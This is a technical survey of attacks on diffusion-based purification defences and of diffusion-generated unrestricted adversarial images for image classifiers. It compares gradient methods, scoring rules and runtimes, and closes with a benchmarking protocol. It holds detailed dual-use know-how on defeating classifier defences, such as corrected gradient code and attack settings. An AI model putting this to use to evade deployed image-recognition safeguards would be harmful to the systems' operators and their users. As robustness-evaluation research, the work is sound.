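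Kang and colleagues reported 46.88% for DiffPure in the same year, using their extra losses along the sampling chain. According to two later studies, their attack on DiffPure still used the adjoint method, although their paper also introduced a checkpointing algorithm for computing exact gradients. If so, the drop of almost 24 points from Nie and colleagues' figure came from the extra losses and other changes to the attack rather than from exact gradients.

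*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reimplemented the attack with exact gradients to test the extra losses, counting it as successful if most of ten purifications led to a wrong label. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 39.45% with or without the extra losses. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer as the classifier, the losses weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy from 32.81% to 42.21%. A loss attached partway along the chain gives the attacker a gradient that has passed through fewer steps. This probably helps when the gradient through the whole chain is poor, and otherwise diverts the attack from changing the label.

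*ADBM* criticized earlier attacks for using too few iterations and EOT samples. Its own attack combined checkpointing with 200 PGD iterations and 20 EOT samples per iteration, and left DiffPure with 45.83% robust accuracy. Doubling the samples gave 45.64% and doubling the iterations gave 46.16%, so the attack had stopped improving.

The paper compares this with 51.13% for Lee and Kim's attack, more than five points higher. That figure is for WideResNet-70-16. Lee and Kim reported 46.84% for the smaller WideResNet-28-10. Changing the classifier can therefore shift robust accuracy by about as much as replacing a surrogate gradient with an exact one.

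*ADBM* also used its attack to measure the effect of chain length. With a deterministic sampler, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps, 41.02% with ten and 41.41% with one. For this defence, which adds only moderate noise, the exact gradient through 100 steps seems as useful to the attacker as the gradient through one. If gradients through long chains exploded or vanished and so became useless, the 100-step defence should have looked more robust.

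### Five faults in gradient code

Kassis and colleagues listed five reasons why earlier attacks had underperformed, not all of them errors in the gradient formula. They measured the effects on individual CIFAR-10 images. The relative error in the table is the length of the error divided by the length of the correct gradient.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few EOT samples | The average gradient varies from one set of runs to the next | Variation falls steeply up to about 64 samples |
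| Mismatched time values | The forward and backward runs round the time differently | Relative error over 90% from 30 steps, about 100% at 100 |
| Unreproduced randomness | The second run of a step uses new noise or different low-level routines | Relative error of 0.007% from the routines |
| Missing guidance gradients | The software ignores some of the ways in which the input affects the result | Relative error above 10,000 times |
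| Misapplied surrogate | The backward run takes longer steps than the forward run that produced its states | Relative error of about 100% |

The time values differ because torchsde, a common solver package, converts the starting time to its own number format and then subtracts one step at a time. If the checkpointing code does the same subtraction in ordinary floating-point numbers, it calls the network at slightly different times. Rounding alone does a surprising amount of damage, though the test used a single image. Kassis and colleagues say that several earlier attacks "likely" used torchsde, but don't show that this error affected any particular published result.

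A relative error of 100% doesn't establish that a gradient is nearly perpendicular to the correct one, which is how they interpret it. A gradient that points in the right direction but has shrunk almost to zero also has a relative error of about 100%, and PGD would take the same steps with it. A gradient with the same error and the correct length would be 60 degrees off. The cosine between the two gradients, or the share of entries with the same sign, would have been a better measure.

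Failing to reproduce the noise has little effect on DiffPure. The larger problem was in DiffHammer, Kaibo Wang and colleagues' 2024 attack on purification defences. According to Kassis and colleagues, its code runs the defence forward with steps of 0.01 and stores the states, but computes the backward pass as if the steps were 0.02. A proper surrogate uses the longer steps in both directions. Some of the measured error could be random variation, since chains with different step lengths draw different noise unless the software matches the noise.

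With corrected code, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05% when the test purified each finished adversarial image once. The earlier checkpointed attack in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* had reduced it to 62.11% with the same classifier and the same kind of scoring. Kassis and colleagues take the 14-point difference as confirmation that the older gradients were faulty. But their attack used 128 EOT samples, where earlier work typically used 10 to 20, and only ten iterations, where earlier work used up to 100. They also tested on their own set of 256 images.

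The older figure is also close to the 63.60% that Lee and Kim got from AutoAttack with a surrogate gradient. AutoAttack may do badly against a randomised defence when it uses few EOT samples. In that case, much of the improvement could come from the additional samples rather than from corrected gradients.

A second comparison purifies the finished image 20 times and counts the attack as successful if any of the results gets a wrong label. Under this rule, the older attack left 56.25% of images correctly classified, while the attack by Kassis and colleagues left 30.86% with only ten EOT samples and 20 iterations. Extra samples can't account for the 25-point difference, so a difference in the gradient code is more plausible, although the two figures come from separate programs run on different images.

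### One purification, the worst of ten, or a vote

Because DiffPure is random, the same attacked image may fool the classifier in one run and not in the next. Researchers have to decide how often it must succeed. Suppose that a purification of the image leads to a wrong label with probability $p$, independently each time. The probability that the attack counts as successful is then

$$\text{single: } p,\qquad \text{worst of } n:\; 1-(1-p)^n,\qquad \text{majority of } n:\; \sum_{k>n/2}\binom nk p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

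For ten purifications, the three rules give very different results for the same image:

| Chance of error per run | Single | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 5% |
| 60% | 60% | 99.99% | 63% |

DiffHammer introduced the worst-case rule for attackers who can submit the same image repeatedly, as when trying to log in. A spam or phishing filter may allow even more attempts. Kassis and colleagues propose the majority vote as a better way to run the defence, because the attacker then needs more than one lucky purification. With a WideResNet-70-16 classifier, DiffPure's robust accuracy rose from 39.45% with ten votes to 47.72% with 128, even though the attack in the larger test also used 128 EOT samples.

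The worst-case rule is harsh because the test purifies the image ten times after every attack iteration and stops at the first error. An attack of 100 iterations therefore allows up to 1,000 chances for an error. An image with a 1% chance of a wrong label even without an attack will almost certainly be mislabeled at least once in 1,000 tests. Kassis and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images (89.06%) with only one purification each, so some of the failures under attack may not be caused by the attack.

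Their worst-case results for DiffPure with WideResNet-70-16 are below, next to the results in DiffHammer's paper for attacks with the same names. "Standard" means an attack that uses the full gradient and no special losses.

| Attack | Gradient code | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard, PGD | DiffHammer's | 36.91% | – |
| Standard, AutoAttack | Corrected | 17.19% | 39.45% |
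| Kang and colleagues' | DiffHammer's | 33.79% | – |
| Kang and colleagues' | Corrected | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | DiffHammer's | 22.66% | – |
| DiffHammer | Corrected | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| BPDA | Identity | 32.81% | 72.27% |

The largest drop, from 36.91% to 17.19%, combines new gradient code with a switch from PGD to AutoAttack. The other two pairs use the same named attack and still fall by 18.2 and 12.5 points, which makes the gradient a more likely cause. The defence may also have differed. If DiffHammer ran it with steps of 0.01, its purifier took ten steps, whereas the original DiffPure takes 100.

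The BPDA result is another reason to distrust the older code. BPDA skips the purifier's derivative entirely, yet it reduced robust accuracy to 32.81%, while the supposedly full gradient reduced it only to 36.91%. A correct full gradient should have reduced it below 32.81%. However, these results also come from different programs, and Kassis and colleagues ran BPDA themselves.

They also ran the corrected standard attack under the same protocol, so comparing it with BPDA nearly isolates the effect of the gradient. Robust accuracy was lower with the exact gradient than with BPDA, by 15.6 points under the worst-case rule and 32.8 points under the majority vote. The difference is smaller under the worst-case rule because even a weak attack benefits from so many chances to succeed. When Lee and Kim tested BPDA against DiffPure by purifying only the finished image, robust accuracy was 81.45%.

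Kassis and colleagues tested the surrogate chain just as directly. Using AutoAttack and a majority vote over ten purifications, they measured a robust accuracy of 43.75% with a correctly implemented surrogate and 39.45% with the exact gradient. They call this unequivocal proof that the exact gradient is better. The difference is 11 images out of 256. That is convincing if the exact gradient fooled the classifier on 11 additional images and lost none, but chance could explain it if the exact gradient gained 21 and lost ten. They don't report these counts. In any case, the surrogate's disadvantage is far smaller than that of BPDA or the adjoint method.

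### Two figures for Kang and colleagues' attack

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) separates making the adversarial images from scoring them. It saves each attacked image, then purifies it again either once or 50 times. With 50 purifications, it averages the classifier's outputs before choosing a label. The attack is a version of PGD with an adaptive step size, and it uses checkpointed gradients, 100 iterations and 20 EOT samples.

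| Attack on DiffPure | As originally reported | One new purification | Average of 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MEFA | – | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Kang and colleagues' | 46.88% | 55.49% | 61.57% |

On the same 510 images, with one new purification each, the exact-gradient attack did almost ten points better than Kang and colleagues' attack. But their paper had reported 46.88%, almost the same as the exact-gradient attack's result. MEFA attributes the discrepancy to scoring. An attack that checks for success while it is still running may stop after one purification that happens to fail, and the image it saves may not fool the defence again.

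Suppose purification leads to the wrong label 20% of the time. If the attack tests the image after every iteration, it has an 89% chance of seeing an error within ten iterations, even if the image doesn't get more adversarial. The same image would fool the classifier only 20% of the time after one new purification, and almost never when the result is averaged over 50 purifications. This would explain why Kang and colleagues' attack looked weaker at each stage of the table.

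Under the exact-gradient attack, averaging instead lowered accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75%, even though it raised accuracy on clean images from 89.00% to 93.33%. The attack must therefore have produced many images that were mislabelled in most runs. A second defence that MEFA tested, based on a different diffusion model, showed a similar discrepancy. Kang and colleagues had reported 54.69% accuracy under attack, the rerun gave 64.70%, and the exact-gradient attack gave 40.20%.

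Scoring is a plausible explanation for the 8.6-point discrepancy, but the original and repeated tests also used different images and may have used different settings. Randomness in purification probably doesn't explain the discrepancy alone. In three trials on the same 60 images, with each image purified once per trial, robust accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33%, with a standard deviation of 5.36 points. For 510 images, comparable variation would give a standard deviation of about two points.

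The ten-point advantage over Kang and colleagues' attack does not isolate the effect of the gradient either, because the two attacks also maximize different losses. MEFA treats the extra losses as a gradient approximation, but an attacker can compute the exact gradient of a loss with extra terms. Adding those terms changes the objective, and the new objective may or may not be better at changing the label. The adjoint method, by contrast, gives an inaccurate gradient of whatever loss the attacker chooses.

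MEFA also reran the surrogate attack, which reduced accuracy to 50.39% after one purification. MEFA's own PGD attack reduced it to 43.53%. The comparison is flawed because accuracy on clean images was 80.00% in the surrogate test and 88.82% in the PGD test. The two tests therefore seem to have used different purifiers, perhaps because the shorter chain in the surrogate test purified the images as well as supplying the gradients.

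When the test purified each final adversarial CIFAR-10 image once, the exact-gradient attacks in MEFA and *DiffBreak* reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to between 43.53% and 48.05%. Lee and Kim's 20-step surrogate had already reduced it to 46.84% in their own test, although it was 50.39% in the rerun. By this measure, most of DiffPure's decline came from abandoning the adjoint method in 2023. Later improvements in gradient accuracy made much less difference, and much of the drop to 17.19% came from a harsher success rule.

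Exact gradients may matter more for larger images. On ImageNet, DiffPure uses 150 denoising steps, but limited memory forced Lee and Kim to use a surrogate with ten. Against a ResNet-50 classifier with a perturbation limit of 4/255, their attack reduced accuracy to 38.71%, only slightly below the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues had reported with adjoint gradients. MEFA, which uses the exact gradient, reduced it to 24%. That test used only 100 images and ran for 50 iterations instead of 20, so the exact gradient may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is too large to dismiss as sampling error.

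### Guided purifiers and inner loops

Some purifiers use the input image throughout the denoising process. GDMP, a 2022 defence by Jinyi Wang and colleagues, purifies a CIFAR-10 image in four rounds of 36 steps and pulls it back towards the input at every step. This guidance keeps the content recognizable, but it also gives adversarial changes another way into the result. Lee and Kim compared three versions of the defence, using BPDA and PGD with a surrogate chain:

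| Guidance | BPDA | Surrogate gradient |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel difference | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The three versions look equally robust under BPDA. Attacks with the better gradient show that guidance reduces robustness and that the version that best preserves the input's structure is by far the least robust. A poor gradient can therefore inflate the measured robustness of every design and hide which one is best.

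To compute the complete gradient, the software has to follow the input's influence through the guidance at every step. Consider a simple guided step that moves the current image a fraction $c$ of the way towards the input $x$:

$$x_{t-1}=x_t-c\,(x_t-x)$$

If the chain starts from pure noise, so that $x$ enters only through the guidance pull, the derivative of the result after $N$ steps with respect to $x$ is $1-(1-c)^N$. With $c=0.1$ and 36 steps, the derivative is about 0.98, but software that treats the pull as a constant returns zero. In real defences, the pull is usually the gradient of a distance, so the attacker needs a second derivative, which automatic differentiation normally doesn't track unless the programmer asks for it.

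MimicDiffusion, a 2024 defence, generates its output from noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67% with WideResNet-28-10. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradients in their attack, robust accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purifications. A majority vote is harder to attack than a single purification, so the change in scoring can't explain the drop.

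The effect on GDMP was much smaller, despite the large relative error in the table of faults. An error more than 10,000 times as long as the correct gradient means that the incomplete gradient was thousands of times too long. Kassis and colleagues call such a gradient essentially meaningless for optimization, but by their account, Lee and Kim's attack also lacked guidance gradients and still brought GDMP down to about 24%. The complete gradient lowered this to 19.53% under single scoring. PGD ignores the gradient's length, so a gradient that is far too long can still produce a strong attack if enough of its components have the right sign.

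Other purifiers run an optimization of their own on each image. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, warn that attacks can end up testing an easier defence if they leave out this inner loop or fail to track the higher-order gradients through it. Their purifier denoises the current image $x_i$ at several noise levels, combines the results into a target $T(x_i)$, and moves the image towards it. With plain gradient descent and a step size $\eta$, one step is

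$$x_{i+1}=x_i-\eta\,\nabla_{x_i}\big\|T-x_i\big\|^2=(1-2\eta)\,x_i+2\eta\,T(x_i)$$

To save compute, the purifier treats $T$ as fixed when it calculates its own gradient. An attacker can't do the same, because changing the input changes every later target. The correct Jacobian of the step is

$$(1-2\eta)\,I+2\eta\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial x_i}$$

and the second term contains all of the denoising network's derivatives. If the attack's backward pass also treats the targets as fixed, that term disappears at every step. After $M$ steps, only the constant $(1-2\eta)^M$ remains. If the software instead treats the whole inner gradient as a constant, it returns exactly the identity. In both cases (assuming $\eta$ is below one half), PGD takes the same steps as BPDA with an identity backward pass, even though the attack appears to differentiate the complete defence.

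## Runtime per image and fair comparison between attack papers

Papers on diffusion attacks usually compare attacks by success rate, and some also report runtime per image. Neither figure isolates the effect of the gradient method. The survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed covers 18 diffusion attacks on image classifiers, but its five criteria (success rate, transferability, query budget, perplexity and evasion of defences) don't include runtime. Comparing attacks at equal compute therefore requires using the settings in each paper.

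### The attacks side by side

*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack in two versions. APA-SG uses ACA's skip gradient, and APA-GC computes the exact gradient with gradient checkpointing. Both versions first fine-tune a small set of add-on weights in Stable Diffusion on the photograph, so that the model keeps reproducing it when the noise changes. They then optimize the starting noise to fool a classifier. Both also add a classifier gradient to the predicted noise in the last ten denoising steps, as classifier guidance does.

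ResNet-50 is the substitute classifier in every row below, and success is the share of images that a classifier mislabels.

| Attack | What it optimizes | Gradient through the chain | Iterations | ResNet-50 fooled | Other classifiers fooled |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ACA | Starting noise, 50 steps | Skip | 10 | 88.3% | 59.5% |
| Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack | Latent, last 5 of 20 steps | Exact | 30 | 96.3% | 60.8% |
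| Diff-PGD | Pixels, 3 steps | Exact or constant | 10 | 96.8% | 57.5% |
| SCA | Starting noise, 10–20 steps | Random directions | 10 | 94.5% | 59.3% |
| APA-SG | Starting noise, 50 steps | Skip | 10 | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| APA-GC | Starting noise, 10 steps | Exact | 10 | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| LTA | Final latent, no steps | None needed | 150 | About 99% | 88.7% |

DiffAttack's paper reports accuracy, so its success rates in the table are 100% minus that accuracy. The Diff-PGD row lists the attack's standard settings, but its success rates come from Jiang and colleagues, who added momentum to Diff-PGD to match their own attack. LTA's figure for ResNet-50 is calculated from its averages with and without that classifier.

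AdvDiff is not in the table. It adds an adversarial term during sampling, so it takes no gradient through the whole chain and has no attack iterations in the sense used here. A comparison with it would have to use total time.

### From seconds to network calls

ACA takes 125.33 seconds per image on an A100, including 60 seconds of preparation. During preparation, it inverts the photograph in 50 steps and tunes the empty prompt's embedding ten times at each step. Each round of tuning takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which together are usually counted as three calls. Preparation therefore takes about 1,650 calls: 1,500 for tuning, 50 for inversion and about 100 for the other predictions.

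The ACA attack itself runs the guided chain ten times, then once more for the final image, for a total of 1,100 network calls. A per-iteration figure would therefore leave out 60% of ACA's network calls.

The next table applies the same count to the other attacks with published times. For DiffAttack, it assumes ten rounds of tuning per step, as in ACA, and plain backpropagation. The SCA paper doesn't give the number of random directions, so the table assumes the minimum of one, in a guided chain of ten steps.

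| Attack | Preparation | Attack | Total calls | Published time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| ACA | 1,650 | 1,100 | 2,750 | 125.3 s, A100 |
| DiffAttack | 165 | 920 | 1,085 | 29.9 s, RTX 3090 |
| SCA, one direction | 20 | 420 | 440 | 9.9 s, A100 |
| Diff-PGD, exact | 0 | 93 | 93 | 10 s, RTX A6000 |
| Diff-PGD, constant | 0 | 33 | 33 | 5 s, RTX A6000 |

How much more compute ACA needs than DiffAttack depends on the measure. One ACA iteration takes 100 calls, 3.3 times as many as DiffAttack's 30. But DiffAttack runs three times as many iterations, so the full optimizations take similar numbers of calls, 1,100 for ACA and 920 for DiffAttack. With preparation included, ACA takes 2.5 times as many calls. Its published runtime is 4.2 times as long, even though it was measured on the faster card.

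Both papers also timed NCF, a colour-changing attack that uses no diffusion model. It took 18.6 seconds on DiffAttack's RTX 3090 and 10.45 seconds on ACA's A100. If the same ratio applied to DiffAttack, DiffAttack would take about 17 seconds on an A100, and ACA would take over seven times as long. This is only a rough conversion, since the two tests may have run NCF on images of different sizes.

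The amount of work in a network call also depends on image size. DiffAttack processes images of 224 by 224 pixels, whose latents have 28 by 28 positions. At Stable Diffusion's usual 512 by 512, a latent has over five times as many. Call counts are therefore reliable for comparing two gradient methods in the same attack, but only a rough guide across papers. They also leave out the decoder. LTA makes no calls to the denoising network, but it runs a forward and backward pass through the decoder at each of its 150 steps.

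The comparison changes if the attacks get the same number of calls. ACA couldn't finish its preparation in the 1,085 calls that DiffAttack uses. DiffAttack could run about 85 iterations instead of 30 if it had ACA's 2,750 calls. Chen and colleagues found that more iterations raise DiffAttack's success rate but lower image quality, so the longer run would probably produce a stronger attack with more visible changes.

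Pixel attacks are a useful reference for judging what a diffusion attack's extra runtime achieves. In DiffAttack's tests with ResNet-50 as the substitute, a pixel attack called S²I-FGSM took 5.5 seconds and left the other classifiers with an average accuracy of 40.9%. DiffAttack took more than five times as long, 29.9 seconds, and left them with 39.2%. In this case, the diffusion model mainly made the images look better, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) of 62.6, compared with 79.8 for the pixel attack.

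### What an exact gradient would add to ACA

Preparation takes the same time whichever gradient the attack uses, so an exact gradient increases the total by a smaller factor than it increases the attack phase. Checkpointing would raise ACA's attack phase from 1,100 calls to 4,100, a factor of 3.7, but would raise the total from 2,750 to 5,750, a factor of 2.1.

ACA's attack phase took 65.33 seconds per image, or about 59 milliseconds per call. At that rate, the exact version's attack phase would take about 244 seconds. Adding 60 seconds for preparation brings the total to roughly five minutes per image. Attacking all 1,000 images in the test set would take 84 hours on one A100, compared with 35 hours for the published version.

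Chen and colleagues suggest speeding up ACA with distilled models, which can cut the number of sampling steps by a factor of at least 20. They estimate that ACA could then take close to six seconds. But they divide the entire 125 seconds by 20, and that total includes the DDIM inversion, which wouldn't work with so few steps.

### SCA's twelvefold speed-up

*SCA* reports 9.85 seconds per image and describes its attack as about 12 times as fast as the previous best. Its times for ACA and seven other attacks match those in ACA's paper to the hundredth of a second, so they seem to be taken from that paper rather than measured again. Both papers used an A100, but their software may have differed.

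The shorter chain and new inversion account for much of the speed-up. Removing ACA's preparation leaves 65 seconds, and shortening the chain from 50 steps to ten reduces that to 13 seconds. But estimating a gradient from random directions requires at least two runs of the chain per iteration, which doubles the time to 26 seconds. SCA took less than half of that, even though the 26 seconds assumes the shortest chain and the fewest directions.

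Lower numerical precision, processing several directions at once, or early stopping could explain the rest. SCA's algorithm lists a fixed number of iterations, but in the accompanying description the attack continues until it succeeds. If the program stops at the first success, the attack takes longer on average against a robust classifier than against one that is easy to fool. With a fixed number of iterations, it takes about the same time against both.

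Early stopping can also reduce transfer, because an image that only just fools the substitute classifier may not fool another, and further iterations could make it more effective. A paper that reports the time with early stopping but the success rate without it would be describing two different attacks. For a fair comparison, papers should report the time to first success separately from the time for a fixed number of iterations.

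### What a success rate counts

The ranking of DiffAttack and ACA depends on whether the score counts images that the classifiers mislabel without any attack. The first table counts them, and there DiffAttack fools the other classifiers slightly more often, 60.8% of the time compared with 59.5% for ACA. These images make up an average of 11.0% of the total for DiffAttack's ten target classifiers and 6.8% for ACA's nine. Assuming that they stay mislabelled under attack, DiffAttack fools the classifiers on 56.0% of the remaining images and ACA on 56.5%.

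The ranking reverses again on the four targets that both papers use, MobileNet-V2, Inception-v3, ViT-B and Swin-B. DiffAttack fools these models 63.4% of the time on average, and ACA 58.9%. DiffAttack stays ahead after the same correction for images that the models already mislabelled before the attack.

Classifiers with the same name can have different error rates in different papers. DiffAttack and ACA use the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images, but Inception-v3 mislabels 19.5% of the clean images in DiffAttack's test and 4.8% in ACA's. This is probably because DiffAttack shrinks the images from 299 by 299 pixels to 224 by 224, and Inception-v3 was designed for the larger size.

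The choice of substitute classifier matters more than any of this. When Chen and colleagues built DiffAttack's images against ConvNeXt, the other classifiers' average accuracy fell to 22.2%. With the same gradient method and Inception-v3 as the substitute, it fell only to 65.4%. ACA's transfer rates range only from 54.4% to 59.5% across its four substitutes, so a comparison based on a single substitute could favour either attack.

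### Unequal visual budgets

Attackers can nearly always raise their success rate by changing the image more. For example, with VGG-19 as the substitute and its structural controls on, DiffAttack reduces the other classifiers' accuracy to 38.2%, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 63.9. Without the controls, accuracy falls to 25.5% and the distance rises to 96.2.

The learning rate has a similar effect. In a harder test, where the classifier had to choose a particular wrong label, raising DiffAttack's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 increased its success rate on VGG-19 from 61.4% to 99.8%, but also roughly doubled the Fréchet Inception Distance, from 74.7 to 147.2. A comparison that tunes the learning rate for only one gradient method, or ignores the visual change, could therefore show a large difference in success unrelated to gradient accuracy.

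Limiting the starting noise doesn't solve the problem. ACA allows each noise entry to change by up to 0.1 and moves it 0.04 per iteration, so an entry that keeps moving the same way reaches its limit in the third iteration. APA uses the same step size with a limit of 0.4, which ten steps can reach but never exceed, so the limit has no effect. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless measured a smaller change in the finished images for APA-SG (an LPIPS distance of 0.25) than for ACA (0.37), probably because APA first fine-tunes the model to preserve the photograph.

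LPIPS figures aren't comparable between papers either. *SCA* reports a distance of 0.60 for ACA, a discrepancy of 0.23 even though both papers used the same image set. They may have used different substitute classifiers, image sizes or versions of LPIPS. The discrepancy is larger than the difference between ACA and APA-SG in Jiang and colleagues' own test. A visual budget is useful only if the same program measures every attack's images at the same size.

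Part of the visual change comes from reconstruction, before the attack starts. In LTA, encoding and decoding a photograph already uses up much of the permitted pixel error. But reconstruction alone rarely fools a classifier. ACA's inversion and denoising raise the average error rate only from 6.83% to 7.36%, and APA's fine-tuned model raises it to 7.60%. Papers should report this unattacked reconstruction as a baseline because it shows how much image change is left for the attack.

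An attack program works with floating-point numbers, while an ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. Saving the image changes each value by up to about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and compression changes it further. These changes can undo an attack that succeeds by a narrow margin.

ACA's images seem to remain effective after saving. With ViT-B as the substitute model, 59.8% of them fooled an adversarially trained Inception-v3, and 59.7% did so after JPEG compression. Compression reduced the success rate of cAdv, another colour-changing attack, much more, from 19.9% to 11.1%. Testing the saved file takes almost no extra time and confirms whether the attack still works.

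### What human raters noticed

An unrestricted attack should produce an image that looks unmodified, but automated measures give only indirect evidence of whether it does. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested this with 346 people, comparing three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models (DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP). AdvPP samples from a distribution that favours images that fool the classifier and still resemble the original.

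The target was a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, so it resists small pixel changes. Fazlija and colleagues selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly, each showing a single kind of object with no obvious editing. They ran each attack with its authors' settings for ResNet-50 and kept the images that fooled the classifier.

Participants first had to pass a colour blindness test and show that they could recognize edited pictures. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". Six further images were attention checks. Participants judged each picture on its own rather than in pairs of real and altered images.

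Fazlija and colleagues then asked whether the average ratings were equivalent, meaning within 0.2 points of each other. This is stricter than looking for a significant difference, because a small or careless study can miss a difference that exists. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the attack, so uncertain results don't count in its favour. Fifty people rated each diffusion attack, with these results:

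| Attack | Robust ResNet-50 fooled | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

None of the attacks came close to the permitted gap of 0.2, and the three colour attacks failed as well. Among the diffusion attacks, the ones that fooled the classifier more often were easier for people to spot. AdvPP also made participants less sure about the real photographs, so their average rating fell to 0.59.

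DiffAttack and ACA have similar success rates but alter images in different ways. DiffAttack mostly changes edges in the background, sometimes leaving unnaturally smooth textures or garbled writing. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. This helps to explain why, in ACA's own paper, its images score higher than clean photographs on measures of image quality, such as 5.54 against 5.15 on NIMA. These measures rate how good a picture looks without comparing it with the original.

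These ratings are harsher than those in LTA's small study, where more than half of DiffAttack's images passed as original, but the two studies used different target classifiers. Fooling a robust classifier probably requires larger changes, so *SCOOTER*'s ratings may not apply to attacks on ordinary classifiers.

Automated comparisons of whole sets of images gave nearly the opposite ranking. NCF, one of the colour attacks, had the worst human ratings but the best Fréchet distance (147), while AdvPP had the best human ratings and the worst distance (1,865). Sample size probably explains part of this, because the distance tends to be too high for small samples, and AdvPP succeeded on only about 240 images, compared with about 2,700 for NCF. Attack papers often use this kind of measure, so they should at least calculate it on equal numbers of images.

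*SCOOTER*'s results also suggest testing gradient methods on a robust classifier. On an ordinary ResNet-50, APA's skip and exact versions succeed on 99.6% and 99.7% of images, which is too close to 100% to reveal a difference between them. ACA's success rate falls from 88.3% on an ordinary ResNet-50 to 42.8% on *SCOOTER*'s robust one, and DiffAttack's falls from 96.3% to 45.2%. These drops are approximate because the image sets differ, but the lower rates on the robust classifier leave room for a better gradient to improve them.

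### Changing only the gradient

The two versions of APA look like the ideal test of the skip gradient, since they use the same loss, noise limit and number of iterations. Averaged over four substitute classifiers, APA-SG fooled the other classifiers 69.9% of the time and APA-GC 81.8%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to APA-GC's more precise gradient. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, APA-GC also changed the images slightly less. Its LPIPS distance was 0.23, compared with 0.25 for APA-SG.

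However, the two versions also use chains of different lengths, 50 steps for APA-SG and ten for APA-GC. Classifier guidance applies to the last ten steps, so it covers a fifth of APA-SG's chain and all of APA-GC's.

The second part is a form of data augmentation. At each guided step, APA blends the network's current estimate of the clean image with the finished image and includes the result in the loss, so that the attack doesn't rely on the details of a single image. APA-SG's estimates all come from the end of the chain and probably look much alike, while APA-GC's cover the whole noise schedule. The augmentation alone raised APA-SG's transfer rate from 48.3% to 62.4%, so more varied estimates could plausibly explain some of the remaining difference.

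The exact version may not even need more compute. Without guidance of either kind, ten skip gradients through 50 steps take 500 network calls, and ten checkpointed gradients through ten steps take 400. Classifier guidance adds a similar amount to both. If this count is roughly right, an attacker who can choose the sampler's length gets better transfer from APA-GC for about the same compute, whatever the reason for the improvement. (Fine-tuning the model adds further work to each version.)

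Jiang and colleagues also tried other chain lengths with exact gradients and found that the attack weakened beyond ten steps. They attribute this to bias from overly deep gradient chains. A checkpointed gradient is unbiased, but strong amplification along the chain could still make it less useful. Guidance is again a possible cause, since it covers a smaller share of a longer chain. Running APA-SG with ten steps would separate the effect of the gradient from that of the chain length.

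The better gradient didn't help against every target. With ViT-B as the substitute, APA-GC beat APA-SG by an average of 6.6 points across 12 defences. But against an adversarially trained vision transformer, APA-GC succeeded on 42.1% of images, compared with 45.6% for APA-SG and 51.1% for ACA.

None of the attacks in the first table comes with a test that includes an exact gradient and changes only the gradient. SCA's test of the skip gradient against random directions appears to change only the gradient, but it has no exact baseline. Diff-PGD's paper times its exact and constant versions but doesn't give the corresponding success rates. In SDO's head-to-head test, the competing methods used different samplers. The cleanest comparison remains Lee and Kim's ten-step test of exact and adjoint gradients, but it concerns a purification defence rather than an attacker's own generator.

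### A protocol for comparing gradients

Such a test is well within reach of a research group with one modern graphics card. It could use a 20-step guided DDIM chain and compare four ways to compute the gradient with respect to the starting noise:

| Gradient | Network calls per iteration | Iterations within 4,800 calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact, with checkpointing | 160 | 30 |
| SDO | 44 | 109 |
| Skip | 40 | 120 |
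| Ten random directions | 440 | 10 |

The procedure would be as follows:

1. **Prepare the images once.** Invert 250 correctly classified photographs, tune their embeddings, and give all four methods the same starting noise. Report the preparation time separately and save the unattacked reconstructions as a baseline.
2. **Fix everything except the gradient.** Use one loss, one momentum setting, sign updates and the same limit on the noise. Attack an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one, and test transfer on a fixed set of other classifiers.
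3. **Tune the step size.** Try the same four step sizes for every method on 50 of the images, and choose the best for each. Use the other 200 only for the final test.
4. **Set a visual budget.** After each iteration, save the image as an 8-bit file and load it again. Count a success only if the file fools the classifier and its LPIPS distance from the original photograph is below a limit chosen in advance.
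5. **Let every method run for the full budget.** Record the first success, but continue afterwards, so that early stopping doesn't affect the transfer results.
6. **Plot success against time.** Show the share of images fooled after each second of computation, with a second plot for network calls. A single final success rate would hide a method that starts quickly and then stalls.
7. **Measure the gradients directly.** On 20 images, compute the exact gradient at ten points along each approximate attack. Report the cosine between the two gradients and the share of entries with the same sign.

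At ACA's rate of 59 milliseconds per call, the full budget takes just under five minutes per image. For one target classifier, tuning four methods at four step sizes would take about 63 hours on an A100, and the final test would take another 63. The gradient measurements would add less than two hours. Adding a robust target would roughly double the total, to about ten and a half days.

The final test results should list the images on which each method succeeded, as well as the totals, so that readers can judge whether a small lead could be due to chance.

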